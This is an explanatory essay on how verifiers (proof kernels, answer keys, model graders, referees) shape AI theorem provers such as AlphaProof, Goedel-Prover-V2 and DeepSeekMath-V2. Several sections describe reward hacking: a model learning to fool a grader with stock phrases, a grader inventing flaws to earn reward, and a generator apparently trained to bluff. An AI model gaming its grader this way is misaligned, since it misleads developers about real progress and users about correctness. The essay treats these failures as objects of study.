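Harder problems need better verifiers, because the share of wrong answers a verifier accepts must be small compared with the share of attempts that succeed. If one attempt in a million succeeds, then even with a verifier that accepts only one wrong answer in 100,000, only 9 per cent of the accepted answers will be right. Running the same verifier twice doesn't help if it makes the same mistake both times.

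If the proof checker's kernel is sound and the formal statement is right, practically every proof it accepts is correct. A developer can then keep generating attempts without accumulating wrong answers that make the right one hard to find. People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one.

The assumption of independence is questionable because separate runs of a model, though they make different random choices, share the same training and may all lack the same idea. The chance of success, p, also varies from problem to problem and is unknown in advance. Suppose a system averages one success per thousand attempts across a large set of problems, but succeeds once per hundred attempts on a tenth of them and never on the rest. Then 5,000 attempts at each problem will solve about 10 per cent of the problems, rather than the 99.3 per cent expected if p were one in a thousand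 for every problem.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured this variation by drawing 10,000 answers from a model for each of a set of school and competition problems. The share of correct answers varied widely between problems, and on many of them the model found the solution only rarely. Choosing the most common answer will usually miss such a solution, so picking it out requires a verifier. Agents that read one another's notes depart further from the formula, because a useful lemma raises the chances of every later attempt and an unnoticed error can make them all fail.

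### What optimisation does to an imperfect verifier

The formula for accepted answers also treats f as fixed. In practice, f depends on which wrong answers the verifier is given, and optimisation changes those answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed how this happens when people merely select among answers. They had language models write short programs, mostly 200 or more attempts per task on one benchmark, and used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that passed. Of these programs, those from weaker models failed more often. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger model, GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

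When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each faulty program that was accepted, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. One reason is that a task is probably hard if many attempts at it have failed, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. The models are now old, but the same problem arises whenever wrong answers can pass and the searcher keeps trying until an answer passes.

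Training can make matters worse, because it changes the model that produces the answers. For example, a grader might tend to accept a proof if the doubtful step begins with "by a standard argument". The model can reuse that phrase on every problem, whereas it has to find a new correct proof each time. Whenever the grader rewards the phrase, training makes the model more likely to use it on all problems. If f rises in this way from 1 to 10 per cent while p stays at 0.001, the model proves no more than before, but the share of attempts that pass rises from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent, which the developer could mistake for excellent progress. Meanwhile, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 9 per cent to 1 per cent.

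So a verifier that catches ordinary mistakes may still do badly when a system is optimized against it. It has to withstand the most misleading answers the system can find, and a stronger system can search more of them. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the weaknesses instead of solving the task. If a kernel had a bug that let through a false theorem, hard enough training or search could find it too, which is a good reason to run important proofs through independently written kernels. But a kernel is small and its rules are exact, so people can look for bugs and fix them, whereas nobody can write down an exact rule for what makes a prose proof convincing.

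### Four kinds of verifier

Developers of mathematical AI mainly rely on kernels, answer keys, model graders and human referees.

| Verifier | Cost of a verdict | Typical errors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Computing time, once a formal proof exists | Almost no false acceptances; rejects good ideas with unfinished proofs | Any claim with a formal statement |
| Numerical answer key | Almost nothing, once somebody has the answer | Accepts lucky guesses and bad reasoning | Questions with a known, short answer |
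| Model grader | Seconds to minutes of computing | Misses plausible mistakes; optimisation can exploit it | Almost anything in writing |
| Human referee | Hours to more than a year of scarce expert time | Misses subtle gaps; referees may disagree | Almost anything, including whether a result matters |

An answer key takes the least work to use of the four, but somebody must have solved the problem first. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates problems that need a key from those that can be checked without one, such as a coding task that comes with its tests. RSA-896 is the second kind, since anyone can test a proposed factor by dividing the number by it. A key can be used to train or test a system on solved problems, but not to confirm an answer to an open one.

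An answer key can also be used to check only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries, and an argument with two mistakes that cancel gets full marks. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, observe that almost all AIME problems have numerical answers but none of the Millennium Prize Problems do. Those are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Checking most advanced mathematics means checking proofs.

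A model grader can read a proof in ordinary prose, so it can grade far more mathematics. But language models write false steps that look right, and a grader built from a similar model may accept them. A 2024 review by Yang and colleagues found that studies of models checking their own work had mixed results, and that models struggled without outside feedback. Today's models are much better at mathematics, but so are the systems whose proofs they grade, so a grader's error rate on last year's wrong proofs may understate its error rate on this year's.

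Human referees can assess novelty and importance as well as correctness, but there are few of them and they are slow. The errors in the *Annals of Mathematics* show that even careful review sometimes misses false theorems. Yang and colleagues cite the dispute over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about sums of whole numbers, as an example of experts failing to agree. A group can combine verifiers, for example by having a model discard obvious failures before people read the rest. This saves time, but people still have to catch the errors the model missed.

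### How the cost of checking has shaped AI research

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, so he thinks verifiability largely determines which tasks AI masters. He thinks training works best when people agree on what a good answer is and a program can check many answers at once, each in seconds. In his view, the program should also rank answers, not just pass or fail them, and its verdicts should closely track their quality. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets these conditions.

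Karpathy's *Verifiability* explains the same pattern in terms of practice. An AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward. Formal mathematics meets all three conditions. A failed proof uses only computing time, and the AI can then try the same theorem again. Karpathy expects AI to progress quickly on such tasks, possibly beyond the best experts, and more slowly on creative and strategic work.

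Part of Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks are unlikely to become popular. A list of popular benchmarks therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks, and can't show that AI does worse on them. A stronger reason to believe the law is that quick, accurate checks allow many rounds of training. Nobody has a scale on which one task is twice as verifiable as another, though, so the law doesn't really describe a proportion.

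Publication figures offer some indirect evidence. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted listings on the main preprint server. Mathematics had 47,127 listings from January to August 2026, 33.5 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, while physics listings grew by 16.5 per cent. They then compared mathematics with a weighted mix of other fields that had closely tracked it up to the end of 2025, to separate the change in mathematics from growth elsewhere. In 2026, mathematics was 11.9 per cent above the mix. The share of authors with at least five submissions in the eight months rose from 2.45 to 3.80 per cent.

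Nee and colleagues consider this consistent with AI having become reliable enough for routine use on tasks that researchers can check. The timing fits, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the increase AI caused. Researchers in the other fields use AI too, so the 11.9 per cent could leave out much of its effect. Something else may also have changed in mathematics in 2026. And a count of preprints doesn't show how many are correct.

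As AI makes results easier to produce, checking them takes up a larger part of the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling with computing power and accumulated knowledge, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts push up the cost of verifying the result. The model predicts that people will often skip the check and use the output anyway. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this shortage when they set agents to work on optimisation and physical science. In a few weeks the agents produced so much that the two researchers expected a full review to take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent over a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

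Formal proof partly solves this problem, because AI can write the formal version and a kernel can check it at any hour. Both steps get cheaper as computing does. The check establishes whether the proof is correct, but experts still have to decide which theorems deserve their attention.

### Where a check gives no help

If every attempt fails, the developer learns very little. Suppose 5,000 independent attempts at a theorem produce no proof. If each attempt had a 0.001 chance of success, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time, so the chance is probably lower. But if the chance were 0.0002, all 5,000 attempts would fail about 37 per cent of the time, and another few thousand might well produce a proof. Every attempt would also fail if the theorem were false or if the system had no chance of proving it, and the developer can't tell these cases apart from the failures alone.

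A pass-or-fail verdict also gives no partial credit. A number that differs from a true factor by one digit fails the division test, just as a random number does. Similarly, a proof missing one idea is rejected, just like a page of nonsense. Lean reports where a script goes wrong, which helps with repairs, but it can't measure how far the script is from a proof. Splitting a theorem into lemmas, or smaller intermediate results, lets a system get some of them accepted, but even after it proves nine out of ten, all the difficulty may lie in the tenth.

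A pass-or-fail verdict provides little information for training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on an AIME problem, and that a version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. The verdict carries at most one bit of information about all that text. When only one attempt in a thousand passes, the average is about 0.011 bits, because the verdict is nearly always "fail", as expected.

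A check also needs a precise question. A kernel can't assess a request to find a better way of thinking about prime numbers, or to explain why two distant fields keep producing the same formulas. Somebody first has to turn part of the request into a definite claim. Rousseau's 13 lines do this for fast factoring by specifying a type of machine, an input and a bound on the number of steps. The kernel can then check the proof of that claim, but choosing the claim was separate work.

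## How do AI systems learn from checked proofs?

A program that learns Go by playing against itself needs only the rules, which determine who won each game. A kernel can check just as clearly whether a proof is correct. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) gives two reasons why the methods that worked for games still need changes before they can be used to train a prover.

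A prover has unlimited possible moves, while a Go player chooses from at most 361 points on the board. The prover chooses a tactic, and many tactics need a mathematical expression that it has to invent, such as the 2m² + 2m in the proof about odd squares. A prover also has no opponent. A program that plays itself always meets an opponent of its own strength, so its games get harder as it improves. If a prover is given a statement that is far too hard, every attempt fails, and it has no obvious way to find easier statements that lead up to it.

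To deal with the unlimited moves, OpenAI had a language model write each tactic as text, including any expressions in it. In one proof the model proposed n + 1 as the number the proof required, and an automatic tactic confirmed that it worked. To make up for the missing opponent, the researchers collected statements that ranged from easy to about as hard as the problems they cared about, without having to supply proofs. At first the model could prove only a few of the statements, but each new proof became training material. After eight rounds of this, it proved 41.2 per cent of miniF2F, a collection of formal statements from school competitions, compared with the previous best of 29.3 per cent.

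### The training loop

Most later provers learn in a similar loop:

1. The model writes several attempted proofs of each statement in a large collection.
2. Lean checks them.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model to make the accepted proofs more likely.
4. The improved model tries again, with less time spent on statements it always proves and more on harder ones.

Developers carry out the third step in different ways. In expert iteration, they train the model on its accepted proofs as if people had written them. In other methods, they also use the failed attempts, by comparing each attempt's reward with the average for the same statement. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two pass and earn a reward of 1 and six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. The algorithm makes each accepted proof more likely, because its reward is 0.75 above the average, and each rejected one less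 likely, because its reward is 0.25 below. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

The statements therefore have to be ones that the model can prove sometimes but not always. During reinforcement learning, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) kept only statements that the model proved at least once but in no more than 75 per cent of its attempts. Very hard statements rarely qualify, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of proving a statement on each attempt has only about a 3 per cent chance of proving it at least once in 32 independent attempts.

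### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this loop at a very large scale. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Newer systems have overtaken it, but *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how DeepMind built it.

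The AlphaProof team first needed enough formal problems to train on. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. The Gemini model was first trained on about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The team later used AlphaProof to grade new translations. If AlphaProof could prove that a new translation was equivalent to an expert's, the team added it to the Gemini model's training examples.

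Many translations were still wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems shortly before the 2024 contest, the translator got 60 per cent right when it produced one candidate translation per problem. But a wrong translation can be useful for practice, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The error would matter far more to somebody who wanted the answer to the original problem.

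AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib. Each example pairs what remained to be shown with the tactic a person used next. After this training, the network could suggest tactics for a goal in Lean and estimate how many steps remained.

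A search program uses both outputs. It builds a tree in which each branch is a tactic and each branching point is a new goal. To decide which tactic a to explore from a goal s, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a|s) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1).

Here Q is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and π is the probability that the network gives to the tactic (the full formula also adjusts how sharply π favours the top suggestions). N(s) is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this goal, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried this one, and c(s) sets the weight given to exploration. A tactic gets a high score if the network gives it a high probability but the search has seldom tried it. If the search keeps trying it without getting closer to a proof, its score falls and the search tries other tactics.

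AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses, which rewards short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. For example, AlphaProof loses 10 points for parts that need 3 and 10 tactics, but only 7 for parts that need 6 and 7, although both pairs total 13. This encourages the system to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

During the main training, a scheduling program gave AlphaProof statements and randomly assigned it to prove or disprove each one. The program favoured statements that AlphaProof hadn't tried or could prove only some of the time, and it allowed a longer search after failures. Of AlphaProof's own attempts, only successful proofs and disproofs went into training. Ten per cent of the training examples still came from Mathlib, to keep the network from drifting too far from human style, or perhaps from forgetting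 it. Hubert and colleagues report that the main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, a TPU-day being one day's use of one Google AI chip. Translating the problems took another 100,000, so a single chip would need roughly 490 years to do both.

Some problems were still too hard, so the team ran the loop again on each of them. Gemini wrote simpler versions, generalisations, possible lemmas and similar problems, up to hundreds of thousands of variants for a single target. AlphaProof then trained on both the variants and the target. This addressed the lack of an opponent, the difficulty OpenAI had described, because the system could now generate easier statements related to one it couldn't prove. Hubert and colleagues call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the training happens after the system receives the problem.

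| Computing per problem | miniF2F test problems | Past olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam problems kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Extra training helped most on the harder sets, but the comparison isn't equal because 500 TPU-days is a thousand times as much computing as 12 TPU-hours.

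At the 2024 olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof needed two to three days of extra training for each of the three it solved. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in short searches. It refuted 99 per cent of the wrong answers for one problem and 98 per cent for another, but only 7 per cent for the hardest. It still found and proved the right answer to all three problems.

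### Learning from error messages

AlphaProof's main loop discarded failed attempts, but Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair its failed proofs using Lean's error messages. The model writes a whole proof and, if Lean rejects it, uses the messages to write a corrected version. During reinforcement learning, half of the model's tasks were to write a proof from scratch and half were to repair a failed one.

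The larger version, with 32 billion parameters, solved 43 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past Putnam contests, when given 32 attempts per problem. It solved 57 when it could also make two rounds of corrections. Correction rounds use more computing, so some of the gain might have come from trying longer. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a version on miniF2F that could revise its proofs but couldn't see the error messages. It did significantly worse than the version that could see them, so the messages helped.

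The researchers also turned failed proofs into new training problems. Even a failed attempt often breaks the theorem into sensible parts. A Lean command extracts the parts that remain unproved, and each becomes a separate statement to prove. Some of these statements may be false, so the researchers also added the negation of each one. A separate language model wrote easier versions of problems the prover had failed to solve and harder versions of those it had solved.

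Goedel-Prover-V2 was the strongest prover with publicly available weights when it appeared in the summer of 2025. A later model, OProver, also looks up similar proofs that Lean has already accepted. According to its description on AlphaNeural, a version with a quarter of Goedel-Prover-V2's parameters beats it on five benchmarks. Other developers have stopped training specialised provers and now give general-purpose models access to Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists several such systems, including one built on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

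### Training with a learned grader

A kernel can't reward a proof in ordinary prose, so developers who want to train on natural-language proofs need a different verifier. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built one by training a language model to grade proofs. They work at the Chinese company DeepSeek and started from 17,503 contest problems. Experts scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader had to list the flaws it found and then predict the score. If the expert's score was s and the grader's was s′, it earned

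1 − |s′ − s|.

This left a loophole, because a grader could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and they multiplied the grader's reward by that model's rating. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because the same model supplied the rating and measured the quality, this is weaker evidence of improvement than an independent measurement would be.

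They then used the grader to train a prover, which had to write a proof and an assessment of it. The proof's score made up 76 per cent of the reward and the assessment's score the other 24 per cent. The prover earned 0.24 for a worthless proof if it correctly explained what was wrong, and nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect. It earned 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. The prover therefore did best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finished.

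As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the grader had to improve too or it would accept more of the flawed proofs. Experts scored proofs too slowly to keep up, so Shao and colleagues had the grader write many independent critiques of each new proof and had the other model vote on whether each reported flaw was real. If enough critiques were upheld, the proof received the lowest score they gave. If none found a real flaw, the proof counted as correct. The remaining proofs were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

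In checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if every critique missed a mistake, the proof would be labelled correct, and the next grader would learn to accept that mistake. Lean's kernel doesn't have this problem, because nobody trains it on the proofs it has accepted.

Human experts graded the final results, which makes them more convincing than the internal scores. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Three months later, Aletheia, which also writes proofs in natural language, was producing publishable research, according to Feng and colleagues.

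### Systems that set their own problems

The supply of human problems is limited, and a prover learns little from problems it already solves reliably or can't yet solve at all. Dong and Ma (2025) say in *STP* that progress under expert iteration soon levels off because the prover finds so few correct proofs of the remaining statements. A system that writes its own problems could avoid this by always providing some of the right difficulty.

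AlphaGeometry, an earlier DeepMind system for geometry, learned from artificial problems, as Ju and Dong explain. A program placed points at random, worked out everything that followed, and added more points. It then picked one conclusion and traced back the steps that led to it. This produced both a problem and its proof without any human example. The method needs a program that can work out all the consequences of a diagram, and few other areas of mathematics have a comparable program.

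STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) uses a language model as both a conjecturer, which proposes new statements, often variants of known theorems, and a prover, which tries to prove them. STP measures a statement's difficulty by how often the current prover proves it. The conjecturer learns to write statements that the prover can only just prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves.

A low success rate doesn't make a statement interesting, though. Starting from the theorem about odd squares, a conjecturer could propose that n² + 4,872 is odd whenever n is odd, and then add more terms and larger numbers. Each version might be harder for the prover without needing a new idea. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, report that this happens in practice. An earlier system, Minimo, drifted towards longer and more complicated conjectures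 rather than deeper ones, and STP needs filters to remove inelegant statements. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures also tend to narrow to a few topics even when it starts from varied theorems.

Chen and Li found a condition under which the prover in such a loop can keep learning to prove new theorems. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two if every prover of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving either. The conjecturer moves at random from theorems the prover knows to their neighbours, and the prover trains on those. Chen and Li proved that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially if, for every finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share of the set's links lead to theorems outside it.

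Two simple networks show why this condition matters. If the theorems form a long chain, a block of 1,000 consecutive theorems links to only two outside it, so one step can add at most two. If the network keeps branching and every theorem has three neighbours, a connected block of 1,000 has 1,002 links to new theorems, and one step could double the set. The proof assumes that mathematics resembles the branching network, which may not be true.

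Endless arithmetic problems would also count as exponential growth, so Chen and Li add a second measure, the number of theorems within a few links of those the prover knows. If two provers each know six theorems, but one prover's theorems are all in the same cluster, that prover has fewer new theorems within reach. A conjecturer that aims for a large count should cover more kinds of proof. This measures variety, which is closer to what mathematicians want than quantity, although a varied collection of theorems can still be uninteresting.

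*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes an agent that learns without any human problems or proofs. The agent works in propositional logic, which deals only with how words such as "if", "and" and "not" combine statements. It starts with three axioms and the rule that B follows from A and "A implies B". It builds proofs one step at a time, and whenever it reduces its working list to a single formula, that formula is a theorem. An attempt that misses its goal can therefore still produce a theorem and a proof to learn from.

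Most of these theorems are useless, so the agent picks a few to keep as lemmas. It first discards any that are special cases of others. For example, "if A implies B, then A implies B" is just a case of "A implies A". It then ranks the rest by how hard they are to prove again. If it has tried to prove a theorem n more times and succeeded m times, the theorem's score is

(m + 1) / (n + 2),

and the lowest scores come first. A theorem that the agent has proved once in eight tries scores 0.2. One that it has tried once without success scores 0.33, because a single failure is weak evidence that the theorem is hard. Keeping a hard theorem as a lemma lets the agent replace a long, unreliable stretch of proof with one step.

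After six rounds, the agent had found tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38 as lemmas. The theorems included 30 per cent of 30 textbook problems it had never seen. GPT-5 proved about 23 per cent, but it had only one attempt at each problem, while the agent had made over a million attempts at goals of its own. GPT-5 solved more of the problems when Ota and colleagues gave it the agent's lemmas, which is better evidence that they are useful, because GPT-5 had played no part in choosing them. But propositional logic is a very small part of mathematics, and a simple program can decide any statement in it by checking every combination of true and false. The agent's approach may not work where the axioms allow far more.

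### Can the loop carry a system past its training data?

Arora doubts that human data limits AI. He said that self-improvement lets models generate new data and discover knowledge beyond their initial training. In the abstract for a later talk at Princeton University, he wrote that AI systems can sometimes escape "cognitive wells" (ways of reasoning that small changes can't improve), but that important hurdles remain.

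AlphaProof supports part of this claim. People wrote the proof steps in Mathlib, but almost none of the 80 million training statements came with a proof. As AlphaProof found proofs for them itself, its results on unseen problems rose far above what it had achieved by imitating people. The text it first learned from may have included some solutions to old olympiad problems, though only in ordinary language. That can't explain its success at the 2024 olympiad, because the team froze the system before the problems came out.

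AlphaProof still relied on human data. People wrote the million problems its training statements were based on, and Mathlib's contributors chose the definitions it used. Ota and colleagues' agent shows that a learning loop can start from axioms alone, though so far only in a tiny area of mathematics. AlphaProof's proofs also didn't go beyond what people could do, since every contest problem had a human solution. Its results show that a system can surpass the proofs it learned from, but this falls short of Arora's goal of outdoing mathematicians.

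### New abilities or greater reliability?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this by comparing it with the base model, the version before reinforcement learning. They give each model k attempts at every problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once.

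Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving problem A on each attempt and a 0.2 per cent chance of solving problem B. Training raises its chance on A to 90 per cent but lowers its chance on B to zero. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), the average success rate rises from about 5 per cent to 45 per cent. With 2,000 attempts per problem (pass@2,000), it falls from about 99 per cent to about 50 per cent, because the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 98 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

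In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that standard training with checkable rewards often raised pass@1 but failed to raise pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). One explanation is that a model gets no reward for a problem it never solves, so it learns nothing from the problems that most require a new way of reasoning. Training also makes the model's attempts more alike, and rare solutions can disappear.

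Lin and colleagues saw something similar late in the training of Goedel-Prover-V2. The model became more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed within 32 attempts. They recovered some of the variety by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the base model. But when the model could correct its mistakes, further reinforcement learning also raised its success within 32 attempts. This suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model practises, and it had seen few good examples of correcting mistakes.

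*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by making the parts of a task more reliable. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed about once in five attempts. The model can then complete a proof that was out of reach in practice, even though none of the steps was new to it.

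A curriculum can extend the range of problems a model can solve because the easier problems provide rewards that the hard ones don't. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that this training can take a model beyond the base model's limits. It proposes testing this by giving both models the same large number of attempts and checking whether the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't.

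AlphaProof comes close to passing this test. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems using only 300 search steps per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't match this even with vastly more search, so the training loop improved the system in a way that extra search alone didn't within the budgets they tried.

Part of the disagreement is over what a "new" ability means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so even an untrained one would eventually write any proof if it had unlimited attempts. By that standard, no training could add an ability. It is more useful to ask what a system can do within a realistic number of attempts. The evidence shows that training can add a great deal to this, provided the problems are varied and gradually get harder. Training on a fixed set of problems with a single final reward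 is more likely to make a model reliable at a narrower range of things.

### What the laboratories have not disclosed

Most of these experiments used systems that outsiders can inspect or that their builders described in detail. This isn't true of the strongest models of 2026. In July an Anthropic model settled a problem that, according to Fortune (2026), had been open since 1939. People hadn't found the answer, so it can't have been in the training data. Compared with any contest result, this is much stronger evidence that AI can go beyond what its human teachers knew.

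It doesn't show that the checked-proof loop was responsible. No public account of how Anthropic or OpenAI trained their 2026 models compares with Hubert and colleagues' description of AlphaProof. It isn't known how much of the training used Lean, how much used learned graders or answer keys, or whether the models wrote many of their own problems. The amount of computing and the share of expert-written solutions are also unknown. To find out what reinforcement learning added, researchers would need to give the base models the same problems and the same number of attempts, but the companies haven't released those models.

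## How do AI systems search for the proof of an open problem?

The operators of a trained model can use a few minutes of computing on a problem or several million dollars' worth. They can let the model reason for longer, have it criticise and redraft its own work, connect it to Lean, have it write programs that build examples, or run many copies at once. The strongest systems of 2026 combine several of these methods.

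### One long attempt

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, and the operator can set roughly how much it writes. In a blog post on proof search, Rybin gives typical figures for models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model writing 50 tokens a second produces 30,000 tokens in ten minutes, and its context holds about 400,000. At that rate it would fill its context in a little over two hours, after which it has to drop or summarise earlier work. Rybin also argues that using tokens to extend one chain of thought raises the success rate more than using the same number on separate attempts. This is plausible, because a long chain can build on its own partial results while each separate attempt starts from nothing.

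OpenAI has trained a model to think continuously for many hours. A researcher tried it on the First Proof problems while it was still in training, and it solved two of them over a weekend. OpenAI estimates that it solved at least three more as training went on.

Longer thinking brings smaller and smaller gains. Feng and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think once per problem at increasing amounts of computation. Its accuracy on olympiad-style problems rose over several orders of magnitude of computation, then levelled off. Accuracy on PhD-level exercises also rose, but stayed much lower. Better training helped more. The January 2026 version matched the July 2025 version's olympiad score with about a hundredth of the computation. Mathematicians who assessed the model found that it still made too many mistakes and invented too many facts for long research arguments, and the team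 concluded that more thinking alone wouldn't fix this.

### Drafting, criticising and revising

The team then built Aletheia, which works entirely in natural language. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for errors, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a set number of attempts.

All three parts use the same underlying model, but the verifier can still detect flaws that the generator missed. Feng and colleagues found that a model often detects a flaw once it is given the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that the generator may miss the flaw because training rewarded the model for bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning towards a wrong answer makes that answer look well supported.

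Aletheia scored 95.1 per cent on 30 olympiad-style problems, and 98.3 per cent on the 29 for which it returned solutions. It answered fewer than 60 per cent of the PhD-level exercises, but more than 82 per cent of its answers were right. Mathematicians who worked with it valued that it gave up readily, because this saved them from reading many bad proofs.

Aletheia also searches the web. Without search, the model tended to invent papers, and in one case it cited a nonexistent article for a theorem about knots. After being trained to use search, it rarely made up titles or authors, but it still cited real papers for results they don't contain. Letting it run Python code made little difference.

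The 700 Erdős problems were a much harder test for the verifier. It passed 212 solutions, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. Only 63 were technically correct, and the other 137 were fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct solutions, 13 answered the question Erdős had meant, while 50 relied on an unintended reading that often made the problem trivial. The run ended on 9 December 2025, and the first round of human sorting took until about 21 December. The January model was substantially stronger, so these figures probably understate what Aletheia could do even two months later.

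Deep Think solved eight of the same 13 problems when given about twice the computing. This suggests that the cycle of criticism and revision helps, though the comparison favours Aletheia because the problems were chosen from those it had solved.

### Searching directly in Lean

Google DeepMind has also built AlphaProof Nexus, a system that writes Lean from the start (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). The user supplies a Lean file that contains the theorem, with the word `sorry` in place of the proof, which makes Lean accept the claim provisionally. The agent may add definitions and lemmas but may not change the theorem, and it has finished when no `sorry` remains.

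In the basic version, a Gemini model edits the file, runs Lean, reads any error messages and edits again. At the end of a session it adds a note to the file on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. Several copies of the model work this way without sharing anything.

The full version adds AlphaProof, which tries to fill individual gaps and returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. It also adds a shared pool of partial proofs. Because Lean can't rank partial proofs, a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns the results into Elo ratings like those used in chess. Agents then start more often from highly rated partial proofs.

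Erdős problem 125 shows how the parts work together. Let A be the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, ...), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, ...). The problem is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, for every large N. The agent guessed that they don't and divided the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the last, which contained most of the difficulty. The agent then split that lemma into smaller claims. One was that the ratio of a power of 3 to a power of 4 can be as close to 1 as desired (3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256, for example), and another was that the sums leave gaps near such powers. AlphaProof proved all the smaller claims in under three minutes.

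The full version solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the failed attempts. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem.

Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran simpler versions on the nine solved problems, and to their surprise the basic version solved all of them. In a detailed comparison on six, the full version cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic one on two problems, but about twice as much on the other four. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller Gemini models solved any. The general-purpose model therefore seems to have mattered more than the rest of the system. But the test used only problems that the full version had solved, so it couldn't reveal any that only the basic version would have solved.

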